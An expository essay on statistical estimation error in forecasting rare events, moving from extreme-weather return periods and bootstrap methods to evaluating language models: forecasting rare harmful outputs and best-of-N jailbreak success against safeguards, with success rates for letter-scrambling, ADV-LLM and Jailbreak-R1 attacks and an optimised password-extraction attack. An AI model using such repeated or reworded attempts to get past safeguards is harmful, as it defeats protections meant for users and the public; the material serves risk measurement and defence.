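Climate scientists describe a rare event by its return period. A 200-year temperature has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in any year. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, list several recent studies that calculated return periods from plug-in fits. To test this practice, they simulated 5,000 records of 50 years each, fitted a distribution to each by maximum likelihood and calculated how often future values would exceed the fitted thresholds.

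With normally distributed data, the supposed 200-year level was really a 135-year level. The error was larger for the generalised extreme value distribution, a standard choice for yearly maxima. It has a third parameter for the shape of the tail, which is hard to estimate from 50 values. Its supposed 200-year level was really an 89-year level, so it would be exceeded more than twice as often as planners expected.

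Jewson and colleagues call this gap reliability bias. *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) extends the calculation to 18 statistical models and sample sizes from 5 to 200. The bias is small in the middle of the distribution and grows towards the tail. It is also larger for smaller samples and for models with more parameters. For one extreme value distribution fitted to 100 years of data, an event predicted to occur once every 200 years on average actually occurs once every 130 years. When all three parameters are allowed to vary with other variables, it occurs once every 70 years.

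Some extreme value distributions also have an upper limit, and the plug-in method treats the fitted limit as the true one. With ten data points, the next value exceeds the fitted limit about 5% of the time, although the plug-in forecast gives that outcome a probability of zero.

Jewson's research is funded by insurance companies, which have a commercial interest in estimates of extreme risk. But the basic effect is easy to check. The reference charts come with a few lines of code that simulate exponential data and give the same 2.3% as Gerrard and Tsanakas's formula.

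### Is a reliable threshold too high?

One might object that the corrected threshold is itself biased. For ten normally distributed values and a 1% target, it averages 2.88 standard deviations above the true mean, whereas the correct threshold is 2.33 above it. A town that builds its flood wall to the corrected threshold will usually build it higher than it would if it knew the true distribution.

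Jewson and colleagues reply that people can count how often real events exceed the predicted threshold but never observe the true one. They imagine a government that manages 1,000 independent flood defences, each designed to have a 1% chance of failing each year. If the probabilities are reliable, the government can plan for ten failures a year. With plug-in probabilities, it should expect more than ten but would not know how many more.

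This seems right for planning. A scientist who wants to estimate the true 100-year temperature might reasonably prefer a less biased estimate, but should not then say that next year's temperature has only a 1% chance of exceeding it.

Correcting for estimation error can change how rare an extreme event appears. Jewson and colleagues reanalysed 122 years of maximum temperatures at De Bilt in the Netherlands, allowing for the warming trend. For a normal distribution with a trend, they give the same formula as for MOS, with time or global temperature in place of the ensemble average. An uncorrected maximum likelihood fit of the extreme value distribution put the return period of the 2018 heatwave at 90 years in the climate of 2022. Their three preferred models, all corrected for estimation error, put it at 34 to 52 years. Two of these models also assume a different shape for the distribution,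 so estimation error doesn't explain the whole difference.

### When there is no exact correction

The exact corrections work only when a simple transformation, such as shifting and rescaling, can turn any distribution in a family into any other. The extreme value distribution doesn't meet this condition because shifting or rescaling it doesn't change the shape of its tail, so Jewson and colleagues had to find a prior by trial and error. The best one they tried treats all values of the shape parameter as equally plausible before seeing the data. It is nearly exact with 100 years of data but noticeably worse with 25. The Jeffreys prior did worse than no correction in their main test with 50 years of data.

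*The predictive discrepancy* (Sweeting and Jewson, 2026) replaces the trial and error with a calculation. For any prior, it approximates how far the actual probabilities of future outcomes will differ from the stated ones, then combines the differences across the whole distribution into one number. A forecaster can give the tail extra weight if extreme events matter most. The best prior makes this number smallest.

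For a model with one unknown parameter and equal weight on all outcomes, the best prior is the Jeffreys prior. With several parameters, the best prior usually depends on the data, so it can't represent what the forecaster believed before seeing them. Sweeting and Jewson accept this because they use the prior only to get probabilities that match the frequencies of future events. Their approximation improves as the sample grows, so it offers the least assurance with very small samples, where the correction matters most.

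## What does the predictive bootstrap do when no formula exists, and where does it fail?

When a forecast is too complicated for an exact correction, forecasters can use the predictive bootstrap to approximate the effect of estimation error. It refits the forecast to many random variations of the past data, then averages the results. The method works fairly well for weather forecasts, but it can fail badly for safety tests with few successes.

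### Letting the ensemble set the width

Model Output Statistics assumes that errors are about the same size every day. But some weather is harder to predict than others, and the spread of the ensemble often gives a clue. Non-homogeneous Gaussian Regression (NGR), which Gneiting and colleagues introduced in 2005, uses this clue. If m_t is the ensemble's average and v_t its variance, the forecast is

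y_t ~ N(a + b m_t, c + d v_t),

where the first quantity in brackets is the mean and the second is the variance. With c = 1 and d = 0.5, an ensemble variance of 0.5 gives a forecast with a standard deviation of 1.1 degrees, and an ensemble variance of 6 gives one of 2 degrees. Setting d to zero turns NGR back into Model Output Statistics.

Siegert and colleagues choose the four parameters by maximum likelihood, which here means making this sum as small as possible:

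Σ [log(c + d v_t) + (y_t − a − b m_t)² / (c + d v_t)].

The first term penalises a large stated variance, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to that variance. No formula gives the best values, so a computer has to search for them.

The corrected forecast has no known formula either. The exact t distribution relies on the scaled forecast error having the same distribution whatever the true parameters are, and NGR lacks this property. Its fit gives more weight to occasions with a low forecast variance, and these weights depend on the ratio of c to d, which the forecaster must also estimate.

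### Refitting and averaging

Siegert and colleagues therefore use the following procedure:

1. From the n past pairs of forecasts and observations, draw n pairs at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some pairs will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit a, b, c and d to the new data set.
3. Repeat both steps K times.
4. Use each of the K fits to forecast the new case, and average the K distributions with equal weights.

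The average of several normal distributions is usually not normal. It tends to have heavier tails, and it can peak in a different place from the original forecast.

The predictive bootstrap should average the refitted distributions rather than their parameters. Suppose two refits give forecast distributions for tomorrow's temperature with means of 13 and 15 degrees, both with a standard deviation of 1.5. Averaging the parameters gives a mean of 14 and leaves the standard deviation at 1.5, so the disagreement between the refits disappears. Averaging the distributions raises the variance to 1.5² + 1² = 3.25, for a standard deviation of 1.8. The chance of a temperature above 18.5 degrees is then 0.50%, compared with 0.13% when the parameters are averaged.

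People more often use the bootstrap to get an interval for a parameter, by taking the middle 95% of the refitted values. Such intervals leave out outcome noise. In the earlier temperature example with 20 training cases, at one standard deviation from the training mean, a 95% interval for the height of the line is about ±1.0 degrees, while the interval for the temperature is ±3.3 degrees. The narrower interval would contain the observed temperature less than half the time.

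### Why the correction can fall short

Harris proposed the predictive bootstrap in 1989, but without resampling any data. Williams (2016), in *Statistical methods for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, notes that in Harris's examples the distribution of the estimates could be worked out exactly. Fushiki, Komaki and Aihara (2005), in *Nonparametric bootstrap prediction*, defined the version that resamples past data and pointed out that it is the same as bagging, a machine-learning technique that averages predictors trained on resampled data.

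Fushiki and colleagues proved that this version slightly beats the plug-in forecast on average in large samples. They measure how far a forecast's average Ignorance score, calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2, exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the true distribution. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the excess is about 1/N for the plug-in forecast, where N is the number of past values, and the bootstrap reduces it by about 3/(4N²). With 20 past values, this reduction is about 4% of the excess.

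A simple calculation shows why the improvement is so small. Suppose a forecaster has n past values with variance V (dividing by n) and no ensemble. The resampled data sets contain duplicates, so their average variance is only V(1 − 1/n). Their means differ from each other, with variance V/n. The averaged forecast therefore has variance

V(1 − 1/n) + V/n = V,

which is the same as the plug-in forecast's. The bootstrap makes the tails heavier but adds no variance overall. The exact t forecast from 20 values has a variance 24% larger than V.

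In their review of methods, Tian and colleagues similarly conclude that the error in the bootstrap's coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as the plug-in method's does, so the bootstrap's coverage does not in general improve faster as n grows.

Williams tested the bootstrap on simulated data that followed the NGR model exactly, with 10 to 100 training cases and 10,000 repetitions. The bootstrap forecasts scored better than the plug-in forecasts, and their 95% intervals had better coverage but were still too narrow on average. When the data had a constant error variance instead, the t distribution was exact and did better than the bootstrap.

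### Twenty winters in the North Atlantic

The North Atlantic Oscillation is a pattern of air pressure that meteorologists measure as the difference between stations in the Azores and Iceland. Siegert and colleagues used 20 winters of forecasts from the UK Met Office's seasonal system, issued around 1 November for the following December to February. The correlation between the ensemble's spread and the size of its errors was 0.45, which suggested that NGR would help. Without 2010, it was only 0.3.

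They forecast each winter using parameters fitted to the other 19, and averaged over 500 refits. The refits differed considerably, as expected with four parameters and 19 winters. The bootstrap hardly changed the Ignorance score in most years, but improved it in 1994, 2005 and 2010, when the observation fell far into the tail of the forecast.

Almost any widening of the forecasts would have helped in those three years, so the gains don't show that the bootstrap gave the right width. The wider forecasts did only slightly worse than the narrower ones in the other 17 years, which is more encouraging. Siegert and colleagues acknowledge that 20 cases are too few for a robust assessment.

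### Daily temperatures near New York

A second test used 8,879 daily forecasts of the temperature near New York, made 48 hours ahead between 1990 and 2014. For each day, Siegert and colleagues fitted NGR to a window of the most recent forecasts and averaged 50 refits. More refits improved the forecasts very little.

The bootstrap improved the scores even when the window contained hundreds of days. With a 50-day window, too many observations fell in the tails of the plug-in forecasts. The bootstrap mostly fixed this but made the forecasts slightly too wide.

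Williams, one of the paper's co-authors, analysed the same forecasts with 100 refits and found that the 95% intervals were still too narrow. Both analyses found that the number of refits mattered little, so it is unlikely to explain the disagreement. NGR also fitted the data imperfectly, so the forecasts may have been too wide in some respects and too narrow in others.

The average gain was modest. Williams found that, at the best training lengths, the bootstrap gave the observed temperature about 6% more probability density. In another test, on a year of temperature and pressure forecasts for three German airports, none of the changes in CRPS was statistically significant.

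### Why the best training window became shorter

Accounting for estimation error had a larger effect on how much past data the forecaster should use. Judged by the Ignorance score, the best window for New York was 400 days when Siegert and colleagues ignored this error and 50 days when they used the bootstrap to account for it.

A short window keeps the data relevant, since the weather model's errors change with the season and with upgrades, but it leaves more estimation error. The Ignorance score is so sensitive to the tails that a plug-in forecast needs a lot of data to score well. The bootstrap makes the tails heavier, so the forecaster can benefit from a shorter window of more recent data.

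Plug-in forecasts did best with a 400-day window because it includes the same season a year earlier. Williams found that windows of about six months did worse because much of their data comes from a different time of year. Bootstrap forecasts fitted to 20 days of data had better Ignorance scores than plug-in forecasts fitted to 50 days.

Under the CRPS, the best window changed only from 60 days to 50, so a forecaster who used that score would have chosen a short window anyway. An evaluator who compares plug-in forecasts by a score like Ignorance could similarly come to prefer many old trials to a few recent ones.

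### Correcting coverage directly

Another bootstrap method corrects coverage directly. Gaetan, Giummolè and Mameli (2024), in *Calibrated EMOS*, apply it to ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), the family that includes NGR and its relatives for other distributions. The forecaster temporarily treats the fitted model as the truth, simulates many training sets from it and refits the model to each one. This shows how often a plug-in limit that should hold 90% of the time would actually hold. If it would hold only 75% of the time, the forecaster relabels it as a 75% limit and uses a higher one for 90%.

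Let F(z; θ̂) be the fitted probability of a value no higher than z, where θ̂ stands for all the fitted parameters. Let q_α(θ̂_b) be the value that the b-th refit expects the outcome to stay below with probability α. With B refits, the calibrated probability is

F_cal(z) = (1/B) Σ F(q_α(θ̂_b); θ̂), where α = F(z; θ̂).

For ten values from a normal distribution, an earlier calculation found that a threshold meant to be exceeded 1% of the time is exceeded 2.7% of the time. Calibration assigns that threshold its true probability of 2.7% and sets a higher threshold for 1%. Tian and colleagues prove that the method is exact in this case, apart from random error from using finitely many simulations.

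Calibration and the predictive bootstrap adjust the fitted standard deviation in opposite directions. Suppose the fitted value is 1.5 and a refit to simulated data gives 1.2, 80% of the value used in the simulation. The predictive bootstrap includes a forecast with a standard deviation of 1.2. But if estimates can come out at 80% of the true value, the original 1.5 might also be 80% of the truth, which would then be about 1.9. For the normal distribution, calibration amounts to averaging forecasts whose standard deviations are calculated in this second way, with a matching adjustment to their means.

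Gaetan and colleagues tested calibration on simulated forecasts with 25 training cases and ten ensemble members. Their model gave each member its own weight, for a total of 13 parameters. The plug-in upper limits were much too low. The table shows how often the outcome fell below each upper limit in 5,000 repetitions, with the model fitted by maximum likelihood.

| Distribution | Intended coverage | Plug-in | Calibrated |
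|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 90% | 74% | 89% |
| Log-normal | 99% | 87% | 98% |
| Truncated normal | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Truncated normal | 99% | 89% | 99% |

The improvement was smaller on real wind speeds, where the models had fewer parameters. At one German station, calibration raised the coverage of the 90% limit from 88% to 91% for a log-normal forecast. Two other distributions fitted that station's data badly and gave unsatisfactory results. The method simulates data from the fitted model, so it can't correct for choosing the wrong model.

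### When no trial succeeds

Bootstrap methods can also forecast counts. Tian and colleagues predict how many units of equipment will fail by averaging over bootstrapped parameters. But resampling individual successes and failures works badly when successes are rare.

If a model fails all ten trials, every resample also contains ten failures. Every refit then gives a success rate of zero, so the bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero and the averaged forecast gives any success a probability of zero. Drawing more resamples doesn't change this. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses resampling for other intervals but reports an exact binomial upper limit of 3.6% after no successes on 100 requests.

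One success does not solve the problem. If 1 of 50 trials succeeds, 36% of resamples leave out the success and give a rate of zero. The averaged forecast therefore gives at least a 36% chance of no successes, however many future attempts it covers. This makes no sense, because the observed success shows that the rate is above zero. The table compares forecasts for the next 1,000 attempts.

| Method | Chance of no successes | 95% upper bound |
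|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Almost 0% | 28 |
| Predictive bootstrap | 36% | 59 |
| Beta-binomial, Haldane prior | 4.7% | 60 |
| Beta-binomial, Jeffreys prior | 1.0% | 77 |

The bootstrap's upper bound is much better than the plug-in bound and almost the same as the Haldane bound, so a company planning for a bad month might find it useful. But the bootstrap would give a very misleading answer to someone asking whether there will be any incidents at all.

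### Maxima and very small samples

Evaluators may also want to forecast an extreme, such as the furthest step a model will reach in its next ten attempts. A resample can't contain a value higher than the highest already seen. But if no two values are equal, a new sample as large as the original has a 50% chance of exceeding that value.

More data doesn't solve this problem. The highest observed value appears in 65% of resamples of ten values, and in about 63% of resamples of a very large data set. The bootstrap distribution of the maximum therefore keeps a large spike at that value, even when the true distribution of the maximum is smooth. Statisticians call the bootstrap inconsistent here because it doesn't converge to the right answer as the sample grows.

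One remedy is to draw resamples much smaller than the original data set and then rescale the result. A resample of 100 from 10,000 values includes the highest value only about 1% of the time. Choosing the resample size is difficult, and ten trials are far too few for this approach.

With very few points, many refits are also degenerate. When an evaluator fits a straight line to five results, about 10% of resamples contain at most two different points. A line can pass exactly through two points, so the estimated error is zero and the forecast becomes a single value with no uncertainty. With four results, this happens in 34% of resamples.

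### Remedies and their assumptions

The parametric bootstrap simulates new data from the fitted model instead of resampling the old data. Simulated values can exceed the highest observed one, and they avoid the duplicates that resampling produces. In the 13-parameter example, resampling the 25 training cases would leave only about 16 different cases on average, whereas simulation provides 25 new ones. However, the evaluator has to assume a distribution, and that assumption determines the probabilities of outcomes more extreme than any yet seen.

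Which version works better depends on whether that assumption is right. In simulations with normal data and a correct model, Fushiki and colleagues found that the parametric bootstrap did slightly better than resampling. For the New York temperatures, where the model fitted imperfectly, Williams found that resampling pairs did slightly better. But the parametric bootstrap doesn't help after ten failures in ten trials, because the fitted success rate is zero and every simulated trial also fails.

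The Bayesian bootstrap gives each trial a random weight above zero instead of drawing it a whole number of times, so an observed success never disappears completely. With x successes in n trials, the total weight of the successes has a Beta(x, n − x) distribution, which is the posterior under the Haldane prior. This reduces the chance of no successes in the 1-in-50 example from 36% to 4.7%, but the method still can't forecast a success after ten failures. For that case the evaluator needs a prior that allows for successes even when none have been observed.

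In *Bayesian Nonparametric Predictive Inference and Bootstrap Techniques*, Muliere and Secchi propose a resampling method that includes prior opinions, so forecasts aren't confined to values already observed. For successes and failures, a prior weight of half a success and half a failure gives the Jeffreys beta-binomial forecast, which an evaluator can compute without resampling.

Bayesian forecasts also depend on the model being right. *Bootstrap prediction and Bayesian prediction under misspecified models* (Fushiki, 2005) shows that bootstrap prediction is more accurate than Bayesian prediction in large samples if the assumed model is wrong. This is a good reason to use the bootstrap with plenty of data, but the result doesn't help much with ten trials.

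If an evaluation includes several attempts at each task, the evaluator should resample whole tasks, keeping the attempts at each task together. Suppose there are ten tasks with ten attempts each, a success rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task. Resampling the 100 attempts separately gives a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The true standard error, when the result is used to estimate the average success rate on similar tasks, is 10.7 points. Resampling whole tasks gives about 10.2, which is slightly too low because there are only ten tasks.

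This remedy assumes that the tasks are a representative sample of the ones the evaluator wants to forecast, and it needs more than a few of them. Ten attempts on The Last Ones all cover one task, so resampling by task would return the same ten results every time and give an interval with no width.

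## How wrong can a fitted risk curve be when it is extended to many more attempts?

When an evaluator extends a fitted risk curve to a hundred times as many attempts as the test covered, the forecast can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Evaluators extend curves anyway, because even a test of a million queries is tiny compared with the billions that users may send. Resampling the test results is no substitute, since no resample contains a query worse than the worst one in the test. Researchers have fitted two kinds of curve, one that extends to more different queries and one that extends to more attempts at the same queries.

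### A straight line through ten scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, start from the elicitation probability of each query, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A query that the model almost always refuses can still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. These probabilities vary over so many orders of magnitude that the researchers convert each one, p, into a score:

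ψ = −log(−log p).

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has a score of −1.5 and 50% has a score of 0.4.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that for the riskiest queries, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line as the score rises:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The evaluator scores every query in the test and fits a and b by ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

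Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and converting it back gives an elicitation probability of exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). A straight-line extrapolation shrinks the exponent by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, from 6 to 4 to 2.67 to 1.78. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%.

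Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line. The largest of many values tends to follow one of three families of distributions, and one of them, the Gumbel, has a tail of this form. But elicitation scores may not belong to that family. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with how a language model's errors fall during training.

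The researchers tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 queries that tried to elicit the answer. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two versions of Claude and their base models. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.

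The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A log-normal fit uses all the scores, so ordinary queries determine its forecast for the worst one. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it was too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line.

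### Averaging many forecasts

Jones and colleagues also forecast how common the worst queries are, for example what share have an elicitation probability above 50% when no query in the test exceeds that level. They drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each substance. A forecast from a single set was wrong by 0.80 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about six. Averaging the forecasts from all the sets reduced the error to 0.38 orders of magnitude, a factor of 2.4.

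Averaging cancels errors that depend on which queries were in each set, but it leaves any error that all the sets share. The halving is therefore direct evidence of estimation error. If the average squared error fell to a quarter as a result, about three quarters of it came from which queries were sampled. The log-normal fit's error fell only from 3.7 to 3.5 orders of magnitude, because most of it came from assuming the wrong shape.

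An evaluator with only one set of queries can't do this. A thousand sets of 1,000 queries each draw on nearly the whole pool of 100,000, and the evaluator was trying to avoid testing that many. The evaluator could still report how far off a single forecast is likely to be, but Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work.

### Extending the line a hundredfold

The correction that weather forecasters apply to a fitted line gives a first idea of how wide the interval should be. Suppose the ten points come from 1,000 queries and the forecast is for 100,000. Let x be the logarithm of how rare a query is, so that a one-in-1,000 query has x = 6.9. The ten points run from x = 4.6 to x = 6.9 with a mean of 5.4, and their squared distances from the mean add up to 4.84. The forecast is at x = 11.5. The variance factor for predicting a score from x is then

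1 + 1/10 + (11.5 − 5.4)²/4.84 ≈ 8.8.

The square root of the variance factor is about 3. With eight degrees of freedom, the t distribution also widens a 95% interval from ±1.96 to ±2.31 standard deviations. Together, these make the interval about 3.5 times as wide as the plug-in interval. Nearly all of the variance factor comes from uncertainty about the slope.

In the example with a 1.7% forecast, the ten scores would typically scatter around their line by about 0.056. The plug-in 95% interval for the elicitation probability is then 1.0% to 2.6%, while the corrected interval is about 0.2% to 6%.

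Even the corrected interval is far too narrow. The regression formula assumes that the points have independent errors of equal size, but the errors in ranked scores are unequal and correlated. In a straight tail, the rarity of the highest of 1,000 scores typically differs from its expected value by a factor of 3.6, compared with a factor of 1.4 for the tenth highest. The errors are correlated because when the tenth score is high, the nine above it must be at least as high. The correlation is about 0.6 between the highest and second-highest scores, and about 0.95 between the ninth and tenth. Ten ranked points therefore lie close to some line even when its slope is badly wrong, and the small scatter makes the fit look much more precise than it is.

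For a perfectly straight tail, the theory of ranked values gives the error's true standard deviation, which is nearly four times what the corrected formula implies. In the example, an error of one standard deviation would change the forecast from 1.7% to 11% or 0.05%. Jones and colleagues found errors of similar size in practice. When they used a test of 1,000 queries to forecast risk over 90,000, their average error was 1.2 orders of magnitude.

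The illustration also simplifies the fit by predicting the score from the logarithm of the share. Jones and colleagues do the reverse, which gives a slightly different line.

### Why the forecasts lean high

An unbiased forecast would be too low about half the time, but the straight line was too low only 34% of the time. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces part of this upward bias to how the method assigns a rarity to each score. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but its true rarity, averaged on a log scale, is about one in 1,800. The tenth highest score is close to the one in 100 that the method assumes, so the line climbs too fast and the forecast tends to be too high. Estimation error here raises the point forecast on average, although ignoring it still makes the interval too narrow. Other rules for assigning rarities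 can remove the bias but not the random error.

Fitting the line to more points would reduce the random error. For an exactly straight tail extended about eightfold, Schwarzer and Niekum calculate an expected squared error of 0.74 with ten points, 0.16 with 50 and 0.018 with 1,000, in units of the squared spread of the scores. Increasing the test from 250 queries to 4,000 changes these values by at most 4% if the line is fitted to the same number of points and extended by the same factor, so a larger test alone adds little precision.

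The drawback of using more points is that they include less extreme queries, so any bend in the tail causes a larger error in the forecast. Calculations that assume a straight line leave out this error, which makes the forecast too low if the scores of the riskiest queries grow faster than the line and too high if they level off.

### Kinds of query that the test lacks

The line can also fail because the test missed the kind of query that is worst in deployment. Suppose one query in 5,000 uses an unusually effective trick. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about 20. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line through them can be straight and still miss the risk from the trick.

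Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks they optimised against the model by computer. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while the deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one, so the forecast from the test set was usually too low.

The same error appeared with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, extending the line only eightfold, from 250 prompts to 2,050, gave a forecast 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

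Jones and colleagues used the same generator and instructions for their test and deployment queries, so deployment was less likely to include a kind of query missing from the test set. Their 34% rate of underestimates is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform on the more varied queries of real users.

Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error, repeatedly splitting a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The method needs scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts during training, and they tested it only on the kinds of prompt used in training.

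### More attempts at the same requests

An attacker may succeed by repeating the same request. The relevant curve is then the success rate at N attempts, which is the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts this curve with a method called SABER.

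The shape of the risk curve depends on how much requests differ in vulnerability. One tested attack randomly scrambles and recapitalises letters. Against GPT-4.1-mini, its fitted average success rate for a single attempt was about 15%. If every request had that rate, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed on 96% of requests. But 1,000 attempts produced a success on only 93%, because some requests were far more resistant than the average.

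Differences in vulnerability between requests can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write text that breaks safeguards when added to a request, had a fitted success rate of about 27% for a single attempt, higher than the scrambling attack's. By 15 attempts the scrambling attack had overtaken it, and at 1,000 attempts ADV-LLM had succeeded on only 75% of requests. Retrying helps ADV-LLM less because it succeeds easily on some requests and hardly at all on others.

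SABER describes these differences with a Beta(α, β) distribution of success rates across requests. If a request has success rate θ, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that resist all N attempts:

B(α, β + N)/B(α, β).

For large N, this is close to a power law, so the success rate at N attempts, R_N, is

R_N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α),

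where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. With α = 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the share of requests that still resist. With α = 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many attempts. Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows quickly when α is small, but their own formula implies the opposite. A small α means that many requests have success rates near zero, and those requests take a very long time to break.

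The evaluator makes n attempts at each request and fits α and β to the counts of successes by maximum likelihood, using the beta-binomial distribution. The preferred version of the forecast then starts from the observed success rate at n attempts and uses only the fitted α to extend it:

R_N ≈ 1 − (1 − R_n)(n/N)^α̂.

### Why the naive forecast runs low

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two automated judges. For each request they ran 10,000 attempts to establish the true curve, then drew 100 of these as the evaluator's data and forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a naive plug-in forecast made separately for each request and then averaged.

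The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini with HarmBench's own judge. Jailbreak-R1 is a reasoning model that rewrites requests to get past safeguards.

| Attack | True success rate at 1,000 attempts | Naive forecast | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Letter scrambling | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

The naive forecast fails because it treats every request with no successes as impossible to break. A request with one success in 100 attempts gets an estimated rate of 1%, which makes success within 1,000 attempts almost certain. The naive forecast for 1,000 or more attempts is therefore almost equal to the share of requests already broken within 100. For the scrambling attack, about 23% of requests resisted all of the first 100 attempts. Roughly two thirds of these were broken by the thousandth attempt, whereas the naive forecast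 predicted that none would be.

SABER avoids this by using data from the other requests, as the Beta mixture of Tironi and colleagues did with tasks. If many requests had only one or two successes, others with slightly lower success rates probably failed every time by chance.

Spreading a fixed number of attempts over more requests helps here too, but only up to a point. Feng and colleagues calculated how best to divide 10,000 attempts in an example with α = 0.4 and β = 4. The estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

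### An interval that varies one parameter

Unlike Jones and colleagues, Feng and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in their forecast. Its 95% interval runs between the two values of

1 − (1 − R_n)(n/N)^(α̂ ± 1.96 SE),

where SE is the standard error of α̂. The only quantity that varies is α. The formula holds the observed rate R_n fixed, as if the evaluator knew it exactly.

For the scrambling attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the standard error of α̂ is about 0.04, which adds about one percentage point of uncertainty to the forecast for 1,000 attempts. But R_n is also an estimate if the forecast is meant to cover similar requests outside the test. With 159 requests and an observed rate of 77%, the standard error of R_n is 3.3 points, which adds about 1.5 points of uncertainty to the forecast. The formula therefore omits the larger of the two errors. The errors also push the forecast in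 the same direction, because a sample with unusually many resistant requests lowers both R_n and α̂. An interval that included both errors would be roughly twice as wide.

If the forecast is only for the same 159 requests, the sampling of requests no longer matters, but R_n still varies with the chance outcomes of the 100 attempts. Its standard deviation across five repetitions of this test was 1.6 points.

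The interval can also miss the true rate because the Beta distribution is wrong. In this example the interval runs from about 87% to 91%, but the true rate was 92.6%. With the other judge, SABER forecast 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%, again above the interval. Across the 12 combinations, SABER's forecast was too low in nine and too high in two. Feng and colleagues note this tendency to underestimate and leave its cause to future work.

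Their appendix gives the joint uncertainty of α̂ and β̂ and confirms it with simulations, but those draw success rates from a Beta distribution. The researchers don't test how often the interval for the success rate contains the true value, though they could do so with the 10,000 attempts they ran per request.

The appendix tests whether a Beta distribution fits the observed counts. Nine of the 12 combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. Passing is only weak evidence that the fitted curve is accurate for many more attempts, because those forecasts depend on requests with success rates very close to zero, and a hundred attempts give little information about these requests.

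### Requests that never succeed

A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so SABER's curve always approaches 100%. Some requests may be impossible to break with a given attack, perhaps because a filter blocks them before they reach the model. If a share π of requests can never succeed, the curve becomes

R_N ≈ (1 − π)(1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α)),

and it levels off at 1 − π. Feng and colleagues derive this version but don't use it for their main forecasts.

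The difference grows as the forecast extends to more attempts. For the scrambling attack, SABER's curve reaches about 98% at 100,000 attempts. If 5% of requests can never succeed, the true rate can't exceed 95%, and the forecast overstates the risk. A short test can't show which is right, because a request that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 99% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so its results would look almost the same as those of a request that can never succeed.

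Even longer tests can leave the success rate of many requests uncertain. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, without trying to bypass their safeguards, and sampled 10,000 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, compared with 1.6% when it answered each one once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share after 10,000 answers was only 18%, so the success rate for the other 82% of requests could be zero or just very small.

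Small changes in wording can matter more than either possibility. Another model rewrote each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A request that almost never gets a harmful answer in one wording may therefore get one far more often in another, and a curve for repeated attempts with fixed wording would miss this.

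### Making rare answers common

An evaluator can also reduce the estimation error instead of reporting it. When Jones and colleagues tested for any useful harmful answer rather than one fixed sentence, they had to estimate elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling. They took at least 100 answers per query, and estimating from a limited sample adds its own error. If 1,000 queries all had a true elicitation probability of 1%, the highest observed rate from 100 answers each would usually be 5% or 6%. Picking the ten highest estimates therefore selects queries that scored high by chance as well as queries that are risky.

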